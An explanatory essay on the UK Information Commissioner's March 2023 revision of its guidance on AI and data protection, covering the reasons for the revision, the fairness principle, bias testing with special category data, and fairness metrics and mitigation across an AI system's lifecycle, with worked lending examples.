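# The UK Information Commissioner's March 2023 revision of its guidance on AI and data protection

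## Why the guidance was revised and what was rearranged

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's independent regulator for data protection, the law on how organisations may use information about people. In 2020 it published guidance on how that law applies to artificial intelligence, and on 15 March 2023 it replaced that guidance with a revised version. The revision reordered much of the old material and added a good deal of new material, most of it about fairness.

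The main laws are the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which is the version of the EU's regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. Both apply to the processing of personal data. Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable living person, and processing is almost anything one can do with it. A bank processes personal data when it trains a model on its customers' records, and again when it runs the model on a new applicant. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a processor and has fewer duties. Article 9 of the UK GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk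 processing, setting out in writing the risks to people and how it will address them. Article 22, as it stood in March 2023, restricted decisions that a machine makes with no human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

These rules rest on the seven principles of Article 5. The first is that processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. An organisation must also collect data for a specific purpose and not use it for incompatible ones (purpose limitation), hold no more than it needs (data minimisation), keep the data correct (accuracy), delete it when it is no longer needed (storage limitation) and protect it (security). Finally, the organisation must show that it has done all this (accountability). Several of these principles are hard to apply to machine learning. The law firm Slaughter and May asked in *AI & Data Privacy* (2023) how a company can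 keep data to a minimum when the system itself works out which information matters from a very large data set, and how it can be transparent about a refused loan if nobody knows why the model refused it.

### The 2020 text and its legal status

The 2020 guidance grew out of the ICO's work on how to audit AI systems. The ICO consulted on an "AI auditing framework" in February 2020. The framework produced the guidance, a toolkit for organisations that want to check their own systems, finalised in 2022, and a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's investigation and assurance staff. Those staff can carry out on-site tests and interviews, and in some cases recover AI systems as evidence. In May 2020 the ICO also published a companion guide, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute.

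The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) still reflects its audit background. For each area of risk, it describes what can go wrong, how AI may make that more likely or worse, and which controls might help. The ICO wrote it for compliance staff, including its own auditors, and for technologists.

The guidance is not a statutory code. The ICO uses "must" for what it considers a legal duty and "should" for what it recommends as good practice. An organisation that ignores a "should" faces no penalty as long as it complies with the law in another way. Even a "must" is binding only because the legislation already contains the duty, and a court could read the legislation differently. The guidance still matters in practice because the people who may inspect a company's system work from it, so a company that takes another route needs to be able to explain it to them. In a January 2025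 letter to the prime minister, the ICO said it would support legislation to turn a single set of rules on AI into a statutory code of practice.

### Who asked for the revision

At the front of the new text, the ICO said it had updated the guidance "after requests from UK industry to clarify requirements for fairness in AI". It said the update also delivered on a commitment in ICO25, its strategic plan, to help organisations adopt new technologies while protecting people and vulnerable groups. The update also supported the government's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, and in particular its intention to embed considerations of fairness into AI. The ICO named no company or trade body, and it did not claim that ministers had asked for a revision. The government's papers from the preceding eighteen months don't contain such a request either, though some passages come close.

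The reasons for the revision go back to 10 September 2021, when the UK government opened a consultation on reforming data protection law, *Data: a new direction* (2021). In it the government separated fair use of data (using it as people expect) from fair procedure in making a decision, and both of these from fair outcomes, such as equal results for different demographic groups. It thought practitioners had too little specific guidance on applying fairness to AI, and also that too many bodies were issuing guidance. The ICO had stated in its 2020 guidance that any use of personal data in AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle. The government observed that the ICO had so far taken enforcement action only over fair use and fair procedure, and it worried that the limits of the regulator's remit were unclear. It suggested that other laws and regulators might be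 better suited to judging outcomes.

Four questions to the public followed. Are the current legal obligations on fairness clear to someone developing or deploying an AI system? Is it unclear how fairness applies within data protection law? Which regulators should assess substantive fairness, "especially of outcomes", and under which laws? Would it be risky for data protection law to develop its own concept of outcome fairness, separate from that in other legislation? None of the questions was about rewriting the ICO's guidance, and if anything they pointed towards a smaller role for the ICO.

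The ICO objected in its *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"*, sent to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) in October 2021. It argued that "both the process and the outcomes should be fair" and said it would be "deeply concerned" by any change that removed fairness, including fair outcomes, from the centre of the law. It also pointed out that telling people how you are using their data does not by itself make that use fair. It accepted that other regulators had a part in defining fairness in their own fields and proposed a duty to cooperate with them. The ICO may have later published a fuller account of fairness partly to help defend this position, but that is an inference from the sequence of events, and the ICO did not give it as a reason in 2023.

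The consultation drew 2,924 responses but settled very little about fairness. The UK government's response to *Data: a new direction*, published in June 2022, reported mixed views on whether the existing obligations were clear. Around a third of those who answered the question saw risks in a data protection concept of outcome fairness. Many wanted the ICO to help assess substantive fairness alongside sector regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority. Some respondents stressed the value of guidance to help developers use fairness and bias-mitigation tools. These comments are the closest match in the government's papers to the "requests from UK industry", although the government did not record which respondents were businesses. The government said it would consider fairness in a coming white paper on AI, but it had no current plan to legislate on fairness and made no request of the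 ICO about it.

The phrase about embedding fairness comes from a policy paper of 18 July 2022, DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The department proposed six principles for existing regulators to apply within their own fields, and one of them bore the title "Embed considerations of fairness into AI". Under it, DCMS expected every regulator to do three things:

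- interpret what fairness means in its sector or domain
- decide in which contexts fairness matters
- design, implement and enforce suitable governance requirements

DCMS also wanted regulators to consider guidance and voluntary measures before stricter ones, and a longer fairness chapter in a non-binding text fits that preference well. But the department did not ask for a new edition. It was setting out early proposals for all regulators, and it cited the ICO's AI guidance as an example of work already under way.

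The revision was on the ICO's own work plan at least six months before it appeared. The best evidence is a footnote from September 2022, in which *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper* (2022) said the ICO would "soon update the fairness component" of the guidance to help organisations tackle problems such as AI-driven discrimination. The footnote is attached to a passage on ICO25. The response also reminded the government that Article 5 already legally required fairness and transparency from anyone whose AI processes personal data, whatever status the new principles might have.

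One government-commissioned document, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), did ask the ICO by name to update its guidance, but on "AI as a service", meaning AI that a customer rents from a supplier. It recommended that the ICO clarify when an organisation is a controller, joint controller or processor for such services. Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, also wanted guidance on when suppliers may reuse personal information to improve their models. In *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), the government agreed "in principle" and left the matter to the ICO as an independent regulator. That response came out on 15 March 2023, the same day as the revised guidance, and the ICO (2023) said that day that it was still working on guidance on AI as a service. The review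 is therefore very unlikely to have prompted the fairness material.

The government published its white paper, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach* (2023), on 29 March, too late to have prompted the ICO's revision two weeks earlier. By then the six principles had become five, which the government later listed for regulators as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The closeness of the two dates has caused some confusion. *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a post by Drake, Hansen and other lawyers at Covington & Burling, dated the revised guidance to 29 March as well. The ICO's own text is dated 15 March and refers to the white paper as "forthcoming", and the Hunton Privacy Blog, run by another law firm, also gave the 15th.

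So the ICO's account holds up reasonably well, although the ICO is the only source for the requests from industry. The government had a policy that the revision suited and a general expectation of every regulator, but a direct ministerial request looks different. In January 2026, the cabinet ministers responsible for technology and business sent the Commissioner a joint letter requesting, by the end of May, a plan for safe AI-powered innovation, and the ICO (2026) openly acknowledged the letter in its reply.

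### The new arrangement

The 2020 text had four parts: accountability and governance; lawfulness, fairness and transparency; security and data minimisation; and individual rights. The revision broke up the second part. The changes were as follows, with the ICO's own descriptions reduced to three labels.

| Part of the 2023 text | Label | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | Old with additions | More on what to consider in a DPIA |
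| Transparency | New | A short chapter of its own; the detail stays in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* |
| Lawfulness | Moved | Text from the former joint chapter, plus two new sections covering inferences, affinity groups and special category data |
| Accuracy and statistical accuracy | Moved | Text from the former joint chapter, with nothing added |
| Fairness | New | New material, together with some text from the former joint chapter |
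| Annex A, "Fairness in the AI lifecycle" | New | Fairness from the framing of a problem to the retirement of the system |
| Glossary | Old with additions | 26 new entries, most of them technical |

"Affinity groups" are groups that a system forms by inference and links to particular people. The ICO listed no changes to the chapter on security and data minimisation or the chapter on individual rights.

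The labels don't show how much the parts differ in length. In the ICO's PDF, the transparency chapter is one page long, while the three-part fairness chapter is 28 pages. Annex A, also on fairness, adds another 30, so fairness takes up 58 of the 135 pages before the glossary.

The revision moved statistical accuracy from fairness to a chapter on accuracy. Statistical accuracy is how often a model's answers turn out to be right, whereas the accuracy principle concerns whether the personal data an organisation holds is correct and, where necessary, up to date. A lender can hold correct records on an applicant and still run a model that often predicts default wrongly. In 2020 the ICO had dealt with statistical accuracy under fairness because it considered that a system which is often wrong about people does not treat them fairly. Once it had decided to give each principle its own place, it judged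 that a chapter on accuracy was more appropriate. It added that statistical accuracy "continues to remain key for fairness", so the move did not change the legal argument. Two different ideas with nearly the same name now share a chapter, and a hurried reader may confuse them.

The ICO arranged the text by principle for mostly practical reasons. The principles are the foundation of data protection law, and the ICO expected rapid changes in technology to require further updates, so building on the principles made "editorial and operational sense". New material on inferences, for example, can go into the lawfulness chapter without changing the other chapters.

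The ICO only partly reorganised the guidance around the data protection principles. Lawfulness, fairness and transparency are a single principle in Article 5, and the old guidance covered them in a single chapter, but the revision split them into three. Security and data minimisation, which are separate principles, still share a chapter, while purpose limitation and storage limitation have none. The introduction still described the guidance as having four sections. Slaughter and May complained that same month that the ICO's AI guidance tended to be long, sometimes overlapping and uneven in style, which left organisations unsure where to start. The new chapters make topics easier to find but do not shorten the guidance, and anyone who needs to explain an AI decision to a customer still has to consult a second document.

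## What fairness means in data protection law

The first principle of Article 5 requires personal data to be processed "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". In *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle*, the lawyers Maynard and Harrington point out that Article 6 lists the circumstances in which processing is lawful and Articles 12 to 14 set out what transparency requires, but the text contains very little on when processing is fair. They were writing about the EU's regulation, but the UK version has the same wording. The ICO therefore had to supply most of the meaning of "fairly" itself.

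In the 2023 text, the ICO defined fairness as using personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect and that do not have unjustified adverse effects on them. Fairness covers both how an organisation processes data and how the processing affects people. For example, a lender would treat applicants unfairly if it secretly bought their browsing histories, even if it then approved every loan. It could also be unfair by refusing people for reasons it cannot justify, even if it was open about everything it did.

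For further reading, the ICO recommended a 2018 article by Clifford and Ausloos, *Data protection and the role of fairness*. They found that people often call fairness a key principle of data protection law, but that its precise role is hard to define. They divided fairness into procedural fairness and fair balancing, which is the weighing of an organisation's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. The ICO likewise described fairness as partly about balancing competing interests.

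In 2023 the ICO also added a list linking fairness to eleven parts of the legislation. Five of them make an organisation justify its plans in advance by requiring it to have a lawful basis and a defined purpose, assess the risks, build in safeguards, and collect and keep no more data than it needs. The duty to be open with people shapes what they can expect. The rules on accuracy and security prevent harm from wrong or leaked data. The remaining provisions, on accountability, individual rights and automated decisions, give people recourse when something goes wrong.

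The list has a weakness, because if keeping data too long is "unnecessary and therefore unfair", as the ICO put it, fairness adds nothing to the storage rule that already forbids it. The ICO did say that working through the requirements of a lawful basis does not automatically make processing fair. *Substantive fairness in the GDPR* (2024) goes further, arguing that an organisation can comply with every procedural rule and still process data unfairly. Much of the trouble with AI and discrimination is of this kind.

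### Bias, discrimination and the bank example

The 2023 text added definitions to distinguish several related ideas. The ICO defined bias as an aspect of decision-making, found in people and institutions as well as AI systems, and discrimination as the adverse effect that results from bias. But in Annex A it also used "bias" for faults in a data set, such as a sample that does not represent the population.

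Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science whose techniques measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, and some of them reduce the difference. The ICO regarded fairness in data protection as broader, because it also covers the imbalance between an organisation and the people whose data it holds. A fairness metric can show that a hiring tool shortlists far more women than men, but it does not measure the terms of the jobs on offer.

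The Equality Act 2010 is a separate law that protects people from direct and indirect discrimination based on protected characteristics such as sex, race and age, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The ICO's text is not guidance on that Act, and the ICO warned that complying with either the Act or data protection law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

The main illustration in the ICO's guidance had already appeared in a June 2019 ICO blog post by Binns and Gallo, *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems*, and in the February 2020 consultation draft, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*. In the example, a bank trains a model on data about previous borrowers, including their occupation, income, age and whether they repaid. The bank plans to use the model's scores to approve or reject loans, but finds during testing that women tend to get lower scores.

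One possible cause is imbalanced data. If fewer women applied for loans in the past, most of the records are about men, and a model fitted to those records will mainly learn what predicts repayment among men. It may then underrate women even if the women in the data were more likely to repay than the men.

Deleting the gender field does not fix this, because other fields, known as proxy variables, carry much of the same information. In a hypothetical set of records covering 900 men and 100 women, 90 of the men and 60 of the women work part-time. Among the women, 95% repay whatever their hours. Among the men, 90% of full-timers repay but only 60% of part-timers. A model that uses only working hours to predict repayment would give part-timers a score of 74% and full-timers about 90%. Its average score would therefore be about 80% for women and 89% for men, although 95% of the women and only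 87% of the men repaid.

In this case restoring the gender field would help, since the model could then tell the reliable part-time women from the less reliable part-time men. But that has its own legal risk. The ICO warned in the 2020 draft that creating separate models for men and women could breach non-discrimination law, and gave car insurance premiums as an example. Even a bank that keeps gender out of the model needs to know who the women are to compare their scores with the men's.

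Past discrimination is the other cause that the ICO discussed at length. If loan officers used to turn women down out of prejudice, a model that learns from their decisions will copy them. This explanation fits the bank less well than the ICO suggested, because the bank's model learns from repayment records, and the women whom the bank refused have none. Their absence leaves less data on women and can distort it in either direction. For example, if prejudiced officers accepted only the safest women, the women in the records will look like better risks than women in general.

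The bank has to find out which cause applies, because the remedies differ. More records of women may help with imbalance, but more records of prejudiced decisions would only teach the model the same prejudice. The final 2020 text, quoted in Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, already advised adding or removing data where the data is imbalanced, and changing the data, the learning process or the finished model where the data reflects past discrimination.

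If the bank's scores come out even, it meets one statistical standard, but the ICO did not accept such a standard as proof of fairness. In an example from the new Annex A, a private company runs live facial recognition in a public space and scans thousands of people a day, without a DPIA or the necessary safeguards. The system may be equally accurate for every group, but this does not make the processing lawful or fair, because equal accuracy does not show that the company had a good reason to scan passers-by or that they would have expected it.

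This example is an easy case because the company has skipped its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and would be in breach anyway. It establishes that equal error rates are not enough, but offers little guidance on an operator that has completed the required paperwork. The ICO also accepted that unequal results can be justified, for example when an organisation gives more aid to those who need it most.

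### Why unjust discrimination counts as unfair processing

In 2023 the ICO kept its rule that unjust discrimination through AI breaches the fairness principle. Its reasoning takes up only a few sentences. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. An organisation that trains a model on people's data, or runs a model on them, is processing personal data and must do so fairly.
2. Processing is unfair if it has unjustified adverse effects on people, and these include outcomes such as a refused loan.
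3. Data protection law protects people's rights and freedoms generally when someone processes their data, and one of these is the right to non-discrimination.
4. Unjust discrimination is an adverse effect on that right, and by definition nothing justifies it.

The ICO had become firmer since its February 2020 draft, in which it wrote only that processing which leads to discrimination "will impact on the fairness of that processing".

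There is good support for bringing non-discrimination into data protection law. An organisation must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in a data protection impact assessment, and Recital 71 of the UK GDPR calls for measures to prevent discriminatory effects. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) notes that recitals are not operative provisions, but they clarify how to interpret the operative ones. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) draws on Article 5 and the same recital to conclude that unjustified algorithmic discrimination implies unfair processing under EU law, which matches the ICO's conclusion for the UK.

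The step from fair procedure to fair outcomes is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks the principle covers only openness and proper process will reject it, and the word "fairly" alone is not enough to refute them. The word "unjust" makes the conclusion hard to deny, but it doesn't tell the bank what it needs to know, which is which differences between groups are unjust.

Critics can object that the argument draws a data protection regulator into questions that belong to equality law, a worry the government raised in its 2021 consultation. The example of the bank gives this objection some force. The bank's lower scores for women may be lawful under the Equality Act if it can show that the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ICO acknowledged this, but did not say whether meeting that test also makes the scoring fair under data protection law. If it does not,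 the bank could comply with equality law and still breach data protection law over the same scores.

The best reply is that the ICO can inspect the system, while a woman whom the bank turns down sees only her own result and can't easily tell that the model underrates women in general. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes a similar case for EU law, arguing that if biased processing breaches data protection law, regulators can use audits and heavy fines against it, which makes up for weak enforcement of anti-discrimination law. But it also warns that data protection authorities are notoriously short of resources and that some may lack the skills to audit complex systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise describes data protection law as no panacea for discrimination by AI.

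The ICO said it was likely to work closely with other regulators and experts when assessing whether outcomes are fair and adverse effects justified. It would be sensible for the ICO to follow equality law where a protected characteristic is at stake and to use its own judgement for groups that the Equality Act does not cover, which it also wanted organisations to consider. It has not committed to doing so. There is also no fixed numerical threshold for fairness. In a December 2020 post, *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions*, the ICO said that fairness needs a case-by-case assessment because indirect discrimination can be justified if it is proportionate.

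A different complaint about the other half of the definition, "reasonable expectations", is that it is too vague to help anyone design a system. *Bots and AI related technologies*, a University of Helsinki thesis, found that interpretations of fairness had at best relied on implicit judgements and at worst been "mere window-dressing". An engineer deciding whether to use applicants' postcodes cannot look up what applicants expect, and different applicants will expect different things. The standard is also somewhat circular. The ICO observed that what an organisation tells people can shape their expectations, so a company might make a surprising practice "expected" by announcing it.

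The test of unjustified adverse effects closes most of that loophole, because people knowing about a harmful use does not justify it. To address the vagueness, the ICO suggested discussing the options with the people affected or their representatives. It also gave examples that a designer could act on, such as job applicants who expect recent experience to count for more than a job they held a decade ago. The Helsinki thesis proposes a test based on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Under this test, a bank would have to defend its scoring to someone who did not know whether they would be the lender or the refused applicant. *Substantive fairness in the GDPR* instead borrows from consumer, competition and non-discrimination law.

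None of these replies gives a threshold that an engineer could code. Reasonable expectations can rule out some designs, such as secret scoring from browsing histories, but they are much less help in choosing between two plausible credit models that are both used openly.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The bank could check its scores for gender bias fairly easily, because sex is not special category data. A check for bias by ethnic origin is harder. The characteristics that the Equality Act protects and those that Article 9 of the UK GDPR protects overlap only in part:

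| Characteristic | Protected under the Equality Act? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, religion or belief, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability, pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment | Yes | Where the data concerns health |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Yes | Not as such, but a civil partnership may indirectly reveal sexual orientation |
| Age, sex | Yes | No |
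| Political opinions, trade union membership | Not listed | Yes |

The strict rules on special category data exist partly to fight discrimination, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. But they can also make discrimination harder to detect. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) calls it a dilemma that the law generally prohibits collecting such data while developers should audit their systems for discrimination involving those same categories. The British government's Open Innovation Team warned in *Algorithms the good the bad and the biased* (2019) that data protection law may hinder attempts to reduce bias.

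An organisation that wants to use special category data must have a lawful basis and also meet one of the conditions in Article 9. The ICO acknowledged that no condition is specifically about assessing and addressing discrimination in AI, so the organisation has to find one that applies. Explicit consent is one option, but it must be a genuine choice, and a job applicant may reasonably fear that refusing will count against her.

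In the ICO's worked example of another route, an employer uses AI to score CVs and wants to know whether the tool discriminates by religion. The tool has no field for religion, but previous jobs and qualifications can act as proxies where employers have historically excluded some religious groups from certain professions. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and checks whether the tool gives some groups worse scores or makes more errors about them. The employer relies on the "substantial public interest" condition in Article 9 and a provision in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows organisations to monitor equality of opportunity between certain groups.

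That provision does not cover decisions about a particular individual. The employer can use the sample to discover that the tool underrates Muslim applicants, but it can't rely on the same provision to feed an applicant's religion into the tool and correct her score. The ICO discussed this problem in relation to disability. A tool that ignores an applicant's disability may miss its effect on the rest of the CV, such as a gap in employment, so including the disability may be the better way to avoid indirect discrimination. It may also be one of the "reasonable adjustments" that the Equality Act requires. But if the tool's decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, the employer needs the applicant's explicit consent or a different public interest condition.

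The ICO listed "processing personal data for bias mitigation" among the new content of 2023, but much of this material was already in its February 2020 draft. The draft contained the CV example, the monitoring provision and its limit, but not the plain statement that no Article 9 condition is specific to bias mitigation.

### When a guess counts as special category data

Article 9 still applies if an employer guesses applicants' religion from their names instead of asking. When an organisation profiles people in order to infer special category data, the ICO treats the inferences as special category data even if they are wrong.

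The new sections on inferences in the lawfulness chapter widened the discussion to groups. Many systems sort people into affinity groups, such as "likely to move house soon". Data protection law applies once an organisation links such a group to a specific person, even if the organisation thinks of the output as statistics about a population. The law covers both training the model on some people's data and applying it to others, so the organisation must treat people fairly when it runs the model on them, even if their data was never in the training set.

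Whether a guess counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is making it deliberately. It is likely to count if the organisation can infer, or intends to infer, the relevant information about an individual. It is also likely to count if the organisation intends to treat someone differently because of the guess, however uncertain. An online shop that marks a customer as probably pregnant because she bought vitamins, and then shows her advertisements for cots, would probably meet this test, even if the vitamins were for her sister. Many companies could infer ethnic origin from names and postcodes if they tried, but the ICO did not say how certain a possible inference must be before it counts.

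Article 9 can also apply to inferences that developers did not intend. In a passage that goes back to the 2020 draft, the ICO explained that a model may infer someone's ethnicity or health as an intermediate step towards another prediction, such as who will do well in a job. The developers may not be able to tell from the inputs and outputs that it is doing so. The ICO's draft said that an organisation "should" have an Article 9 condition for such inferences, and by 2023 the ICO had changed this to "must". Where it is unclear whether a model is making them, the ICO suggested that the organisation might identify a condition as a precaution, but did not consider this a legal requirement.

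## Fairness at each stage of an AI system's life

In Annex A, the ICO explained how the fairness principle applies at eight stages of an AI system's life: project design, decisions to make before processing personal data, data collection, pre-processing, model development, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, and decommissioning. It wrote the annex mainly for engineers and the people who decide how to develop and use AI. The order of the stages is only indicative, since a team that finds a fault during evaluation may have to go back and redefine what the model predicts. The ICO also warned that the techniques it described are not a complete solution, and that most of them address discrimination rather than fairness as a whole.

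### Framing the problem

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide on loan applications so that it lends to creditworthy people. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, and the ICO calls such a quality a construct. The bank has to replace it with a target variable, an outcome that its records contain and that the model can learn to predict. It might choose full repayment by the end of the loan, or never being more than thirty days late. The second choice would count against people with irregular wages who pay late but in full. If such people are more common in one ethnic group, the model will rate that group as riskier, whichever algorithm the bank uses.

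The ICO's example was predictive policing, where a model may learn from arrest records that reflect racially biased policing. An employer has a similar problem in identifying "good employees", because it can judge them only by indirect signs such as performance reviews and sales.

The ICO listed some related risks at this stage. Simplifying a problem can discard information that would have protected someone. A measurement may not represent the quality it is assumed to represent. Organisations also tend to rely on whatever is easy to count, which the ICO calls measurability bias. These risks overlap heavily, and the thirty-day rule could reasonably be an example of any of them.

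The design also determines the "decision space", meaning the set of actions open to the decision-maker. If the bank considers only whether to approve or decline, it ignores the terms of the loan. The ICO pointed out that lending to vulnerable people on punitive terms could leave them with loans they cannot sustain. A fairness test that counts every approval as a good outcome will miss the harm done by such approvals. The bank could widen the decision space by offering a smaller loan or a longer term.

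The ICO's recruitment example is less careful. It suggested that an employer might design a CV-sifting tool with several objectives, including minimising commuting time. Commuting time depends on where an applicant lives, and later in the annex the ICO named postcodes as possible proxies for protected characteristics. An employer may have a good reason to care about commutes, but it would need to check which groups the objective disadvantages.

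The ICO recommended bringing in independent experts at this stage, along with the people the system will affect, partly because changes cost more later. Those people may include some who never apply themselves, such as the children of claimants when a system manages childcare benefits.

### Choosing a fairness measure

Before it processes any personal data, the bank should decide how to test for bias and write down why it chose that method. The ICO illustrated the choice with two measures, equality of opportunity and equalised odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined both.

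Equality of opportunity means that people who will repay have the same chance of a favourable prediction whichever group they belong to. Let Y be the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), Ŷ the model's prediction and G the person's group. Then:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for people who will default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

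In a hypothetical set of 250 applicants, the bank approves everyone whom the model expects to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 100, of whom 80 get loans | 50, of whom 40 get loans |
| Defaulters | 50, of whom 10 get loans | 50, of whom 20 get loans |
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate among repayers | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among defaulters | 20% | 40% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay (precision) | 89% | 67% |

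Approval rates are equal and equality of opportunity holds, but equalised odds fails because an applicant who would default is twice as likely to get a loan in group B as in group A. This does not benefit group B, since a third of its approved borrowers default, compared with a ninth in group A.

The ICO described equality of opportunity correctly but made a mistake in defining equalised odds. It wrote that equalised odds also requires repayers in each group to have the same chance of being "incorrectly predicted to default". Equality of opportunity already ensures this, because every repayer gets one prediction or the other. If 80% of repayers in both groups get a favourable one, 20% in both groups must get an unfavourable one. The ICO left out the condition that concerns defaulters. A bank that followed its wording would conclude that the model in the table satisfies equalised odds, and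 would have no reason to look at the 20% and 40% figures for defaulters. The web version of the annex (ICO, 2023), which gives 15 March 2023 as its latest update, repeats the sentence uncorrected. A specialist will probably notice the mistake, but a compliance officer who relies on the annex for the definition may not.

The ICO was right that fairness metrics are not always mathematically compatible. If a share p of a group will repay, and the bank approves a share t of its repayers and f of its defaulters, the group's approval rate is f + p(t − f). Equalised odds requires each of t and f to be the same in both groups. But p is two thirds in group A and one half in group B, so the approval rates can match only if t equals f, meaning the model cannot tell repayers from defaulters. If the bank improved the model until it approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it would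 approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

Hardt and colleagues therefore argued against equal approval rates as a test of fairness. Even a perfect model would fail the test here, because it would approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B. A bank could also pass by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which is roughly what happens in the table. They also cited a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 70% repay.

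The ICO asked organisations to explain how their choice of metric serves their objectives and what they gave up, but it did not tell them which metric to prefer. This approach seems reasonable, although two banks with the same model could document opposite choices and both follow the advice.

### Where bias enters the data

At the data collection stage, the ICO separated statistical bias from societal bias, while admitting that the two are hard to consider apart.

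The ICO says training data has representation bias, a form of statistical bias, when it does not resemble the population on which the organisation will use the model. Loan records that leave out refused applicants are an example. Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is less accurate for some groups than for others. People who have had less access to a service have fewer records of using it, so a field such as "years of credit history" may describe them badly. Aggregation bias comes from applying a single model or category to people who differ in relevant ways. The ICO's example was a single "Christian" feature for Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox believers. A bank might make the same error by grouping surgeons in private practice with delivery riders as "self-employed".

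Societal bias can be present even when the records are accurate. For example, a model that favours applicants with engineering degrees may reproduce the historical dominance of men in that field. Societal bias also includes human prejudice in the labels, such as unfairly low marks from recruiters. The ICO suggested setting clear labelling criteria, training the staff who apply them, and involving the groups affected.

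Collecting more records does little to reduce measurement bias if the bank measures the new people just as badly, and the ICO warned against treating more data as a substitute for better data. An organisation that buys a data set should assess it as carefully as data it collects itself, and ask the supplier how it collected the data and what biases it knows about.

### Mitigation before, during and after training

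Before training, the bank can add or remove records, as the 2020 text advised. It can also give some records more weight or change their labels. The ICO noted that even routine cleaning, such as filling in missing values, can introduce bias.

Changing training labels requires more caution than the ICO showed. In the same annex, it wrote that these labels should comply with the accuracy principle. Changing a recruiter's prejudiced mark arguably corrects the record, but changing a defaulted borrower's label to "repaid" makes the record false, and a model trained on it may approve loans that similar people cannot repay.

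During training, a model normally minimises its prediction errors. Developers can add a fairness metric as a second objective, so that the model minimises something like error + λ × gap. The gap might be the difference between the groups' approval rates among applicants who repay, and λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up to narrow it. The ICO warned that a model may meet the metric on its training data and then fail it on new data. It also recommended a "proxy analysis" of the features. For example, if applicants who capitalise words correctly tend to be more creditworthy, a model might favour them and so penalise people with dyslexia.

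Systems that keep learning while in use can also reinforce their own biases. If an advertising system shows engineering jobs mostly to men because men clicked on them in the past, women get few chances to click, and the new data seems to confirm the old pattern. The ICO suggested more "exploration", such as showing the advertisement to some people outside the expected group, even though this might reduce clicks.

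After training, developers can adjust the model's outputs. This is often the only technical option for a company that bought its model, because it has no access to the training data. The company may otherwise need to negotiate protection into the contract. Hardt and colleagues showed how to make such adjustments using only the model's output and each person's group. For the model in the table, no adjustment of the yes-or-no predictions can raise group B to group A's standard, but the bank can equalise the odds by making worse decisions about group A. It would refuse at random 6 of the 90 group A applicants predicted to repay, and approve at random 16 of the 60 predicted to default. On average, the approval rate would stay at 80% for group A's repayers and rise to 40% for its defaulters, both the same as in group B.

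Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in this kind of cost falling on the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about the group that the model serves badly. But the six people refused loans by lot are also harmed, and about five of them would have repaid. The ICO wrote that a system that treats most people fairly and one individual unfairly still infringes the fairness principle. The bank would struggle to justify those refusals to the people concerned. The bank would also have to use each applicant's group in live decisions, which carries the legal risks of treating men and women differently. The ICO noted that some mitigation methods need such data only during training, which is a strong practical reason for a lender to prefer them.

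### Evaluation by group

The model in the table is wrong about 60 of the 250 applicants, an error rate of 24%. The rate is 20% for group A and 30% for group B. The ICO uses "evaluation bias" to mean using unsuitable performance measures, such as a single overall rate that hides such a difference. It recommended "disaggregated" evaluation, which means measuring performance separately for each group and, where necessary, each subgroup.

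Fairness metrics usually compare people along one characteristic at a time. A model might perform equally well for men and women, and for black and white applicants, and still do badly for black women. The ICO conceded that the metrics may miss this intersectional discrimination. Testing subgroups helps, but the samples soon get small. In a subgroup of ten people, one extra mistake moves the error rate by ten percentage points, and the ICO set no minimum size for a meaningful comparison. The ICO also conceded that the same error can have different consequences for different groups, which equal error rates do not capture.

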